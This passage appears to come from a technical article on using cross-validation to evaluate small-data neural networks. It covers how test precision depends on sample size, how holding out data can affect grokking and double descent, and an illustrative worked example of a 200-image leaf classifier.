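With 200 examples, five-fold cross-validation trains each network on 160 examples and evaluates it on the other 40. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses one fold per example (k = n), so it trains 200 networks on 199 examples each. This keeps the training sets as large as possible but takes 40 times as many runs.

The same procedure can produce the missing test curve. One trains all k networks for the same number of steps, records their held-out answers at the same checkpoints and pools them. Finishing the planned run is better than stopping each network early, because a stopped run can't show a later improvement. The comparison by Apicella and colleagues supports this for tabular data, but it excluded datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, partly because small validation sets give unreliable scores.

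Repeating cross-validation with new random folds averages out the variation caused by how the examples are split. It doesn't add examples, so it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 200.

Once the settings and training length are fixed, a final run can use all the examples. No labelled examples then remain to test the final network, and the cross-validation score is only an indirect estimate of its performance. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many datasets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular model being used. With neural networks, the random seed also makes the final network differ from the tested ones.

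### How precise a small test is

If a network has accuracy a, the standard error of its score on m independent examples is

√(a(1 − a)/m)

At 80% accuracy, 50 examples give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Pooling the predictions for all 200 examples would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points if the predictions were independent, but they are not, because each example helps to train the networks that are tested on the others.

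Bates and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 90 examples, 1,000 features and ten folds. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. The same factor would turn 2.8 points into about 4.5, though the factor may differ for other data and models. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation to estimate the uncertainty more accurately. This takes a lot of computation because, as *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) explains, it involves running cross-validation many times, and each run requires many model fits.

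A very small test set can still detect a completed grokking jump. In a task with ten equally common classes, the chance of guessing all of ten held-out answers correctly is one in ten billion. A double-descent bump of three percentage points is much harder to detect. At 80% accuracy, a standard error of 1.5 points requires about 700 independent examples. Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples may require fewer if the checkpoints agree on most answers.

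Choosing the best of many checkpoints or settings adds another error, because the winner's validation score is partly luck. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published tuning runs, leaving out those in which tuning barely improved results on test data. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice, made by validation score, did at least as well on test data as any earlier choice. In about 10%, it did worse than the first or default setting. Studies they review found that ten-fold cross-validation reduced the gap between validation and test scores compared with a single held-out set, and that drawing new splits during tuning improved the final choice. Setting aside another part of the data for the final selection made results worse.

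### When holding out data changes the result

Cross-validation trains on fewer examples than the final run, which can push the training set below the critical size for grokking. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained transformers on modular addition and subtraction. The networks grokked with 30% or 35% of the table but not with 25% or less. At 20%, training for twice as long did not help.

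Suppose someone has exactly 30% of such a table. Five-fold cross-validation trains each network on 24% of the table, so all five might fail even though a run on all the available data would succeed. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 27%, and leave-one-out on almost 30%. The limit also depends on training time, since some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised with even less data after millions of epochs.

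A network's chance of generalizing can change sharply with the number of training examples. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters to calculate ab + cd modulo 10, where each letter is a digit. Four of ten runs reached at least 70% test accuracy with 2,000 examples, and all ten did with 3,000. Holding out a third of 3,000 examples for validation could therefore make a run likely to fail when it would otherwise reliably succeed. Test accuracy lagged training accuracy only briefly in the example runs Ootani plots, so the experiment shows how much data the network needs rather than how long a plateau lasts.

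Near the interpolation threshold, a smaller training set can also move the double-descent peak. The earlier formula for linear regression, with r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, shows how far this can mislead:

| Features | Excess error with all 200 examples | Excess error in ten-fold training (180) | Excess error in five-fold training (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Infinite |
| 200 | Infinite | 2.4 | 1.2 |

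Five-fold cross-validation greatly overestimates the final model's error with 160 features, where the true error is only moderately high, and greatly underestimates it with 200 features, where the true error is very high. Neural networks can have the same problem, since Huang and colleagues found a dip across model sizes in modular addition only with the smaller training sets.

One check is to compare training sets of several sizes, for instance by running both five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation. As the training sets grow, a sudden drop in held-out error suggests a critical dataset size, and a rise suggests a double-descent peak. If the error falls smoothly, neither is likely at nearby sizes. Well-chosen weight decay reduces the double-descent peak, and large networks trained on small datasets are usually far past the interpolation threshold, where the peak occurs.

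### Changing the training to test a reading

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* notes that similar learning curves can have different causes. Changing the training procedure may distinguish these causes, but the effects appear mainly in test performance, so one still needs held-out answers from cross-validation. In the table, "tested" means that experiments, often on much larger datasets, support the prediction, and "inferred" means that the prediction only follows from the explanations.

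| Change | Lasting overfitting | Double-descent peak | Plateau before grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | A modest gain at most (inferred) | The peak shrinks or disappears at a suitable strength (tested) | The jump comes sooner, unless the network can no longer fit its examples (tested on arithmetic) |
| Wider network | Little change (inferred) | Error falls at a model-wise peak (tested) | The jump often comes sooner (tested on arithmetic) |
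| Longer training | No repair (by definition) | Error falls at an epoch-wise peak (tested) but changes little at a model-wise one (inferred) | Test accuracy eventually jumps (tested) |
| Smaller starting weights | Little change (inferred) | No clear prediction | The delay shrinks or disappears (tested) |
| Correcting wrong labels | A gain if they caused the errors (inferred) | The peak usually shrinks or disappears (tested) | A gain if many labels were wrong (tested on arithmetic) |
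| Averaging several seeds | A gain only where the networks' errors differ (inferred) | The largest gain is near the peak (tested) | Little gain until some networks jump (inferred) |

Stronger weight decay should help somewhat under several explanations of the curve, so the shape of the pooled test curve is more informative than its final value. A late jump that moves earlier suggests grokking, while a bump that flattens suggests double descent. No improvement is weak evidence for lasting overfitting, since weight decay can also stop a network from learning a faint but useful feature.

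Several weight decay strengths are worth trying, spaced by factors of ten. Manir and Rupa got the shortest delays at 0.001 for fully connected networks trained with gradient descent and at 5 for transformers trained with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, so a good value for one optimiser is no guide to another. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) reports that test error can fall, rise and fall again as weight decay gets stronger, even without label noise. Comparing only two strengths can therefore lead one to adjust weight decay in the wrong direction. In one of Ootani's experiments, the share of successful runs rose from 20% to 90% with stronger weight decay and then dropped to zero.

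These effects may not carry over to other late improvements. When Humayun and colleagues raised weight decay from 0 to 1 on MNIST, the improvement on adversarial examples came later. Wider and deeper networks improved earlier.

Reducing the starting weights is most useful when they are unusually large, as they were in the deep networks of Fan and colleagues. If they are of ordinary size, reducing them probably won't reveal much. Xu and colleagues showed that suitable settings can remove the delay in ridge regression.

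Correcting labels is useful however one interprets the training curve, but test error can still peak on a clean dataset. Gu and colleagues found double descent with 4,000 MNIST images when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. A five-layer convolutional network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had a peak even without added label noise.

Single runs are poor evidence for any of these comparisons. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding errors. Of 300 runs, 49 switched between success and failure, although the overall success rate did not detectably change. Three striking effects seen in single runs vanished when Ootani used more seeds. Even with ten seeds per setting, Ootani treats differences in success rate below about 30 percentage points as noise.

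### A classifier with 200 examples

Suppose a project has 200 photographs of leaves, half healthy and half diseased, and a convolutional network with 100,000 parameters. Training accuracy reaches 100% at epoch 30, and the run ends at epoch 300. Someone has to decide whether to continue training without a validation set. The results below are invented to show the reasoning.

Some readings of the curves are unlikely from the start. The interpolation threshold for 200 examples and two outputs is around 400 parameters by Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, so the network is probably far past a model-wise peak. An epoch-wise peak should lie near epoch 30. Grokking is unlikely on photographs with ordinary starting weights. The training loss is small but not exactly zero, so rounding errors have not stopped learning.

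The next step is five-fold cross-validation with each run extended to 3,000 epochs. The pooled held-out answers are:

| Epoch | Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | 74% |
| 30 | 140 | 70% |
| 300 | 144 | 72% |
| 3,000 | 145 | 72.5% |

The standard error is about 3 percentage points, or 5 with the wider intervals from the simulation by Bates and colleagues. The networks are clearly better than guessing, and there is no late jump. The dip at epoch 30, a net loss of 8 correct answers since epoch 10, looks like a small double-descent bump but is weak evidence for one. Suppose 20 answers went from right to wrong between those epochs and 12 went the other way. If each change were equally likely in either direction, a net change of about √32, or 6 answers, would be typical.

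Wrong labels could cause a bump or just make the classifier worse, so an expert relabels all 200 photographs without seeing the old labels or the predictions. Checking only the photographs that the networks got wrong would inflate the score, because with two classes every correction would turn an error into a success. The expert finds ten wrong labels. The project then repeats the five-fold runs with three strengths of weight decay and three seeds, 45 runs in all. Accuracy is between 75% and 78% at every strength and does not rise late in training. Averaging the predictions across seeds gives 79% at the middle strength.

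These differences are too small to identify the best setting. The overfitting is probably lasting, because the gap between training and test accuracy persisted through much longer training. A sensible decision is to stop extending the training, keep the corrected labels and the middle weight decay, train three networks on all 200 photographs for 300 epochs, and average their probabilities. The resulting classifier's accuracy on similar photographs is probably between the high sixties and the high eighties.

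A jump could still come after epoch 3,000, or training on 200 photographs could give a different result from training on 160. Ten-fold cross-validation would partly check the second possibility. Sampling error could also hide a small double-descent bump. Testing the final classifier on 100 new labelled photographs, used only for testing, would measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

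If the 200 examples instead came from a table that follows an exact rule, and every fold stayed near chance, it would make sense to hold out only ten examples and train much longer on the other 190 with weight decay. Ten would be enough to reveal a jump in accuracy.

### When only new labels can decide

If that longer run also stays at chance, there may be no rule to learn, too few examples to learn it from, or too little training. More training can confirm the last explanation if accuracy jumps, but can't rule it out if accuracy stays at chance. Two rules may also agree on all 200 examples and disagree on every new one. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the task or new labels.

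New labels are also necessary when the difference that matters is smaller than the sampling error. Cross-validation cannot show how a leaf classifier will do on photographs from another farm if all 200 came from one. It also cannot test a class with a single example, because holding out that example leaves the network none to learn from.

Labels from a related task can sometimes help a network generalise. Singh and colleagues trained a network on 35% of a table modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second network on 20% of a table modulo 107, using the first network's output probabilities as additional targets. The second network generalised quickly, although ordinary training on the same 20% had failed. With another pair of tasks, one would still need some labelled examples from the new task to check whether the transfer had worked.
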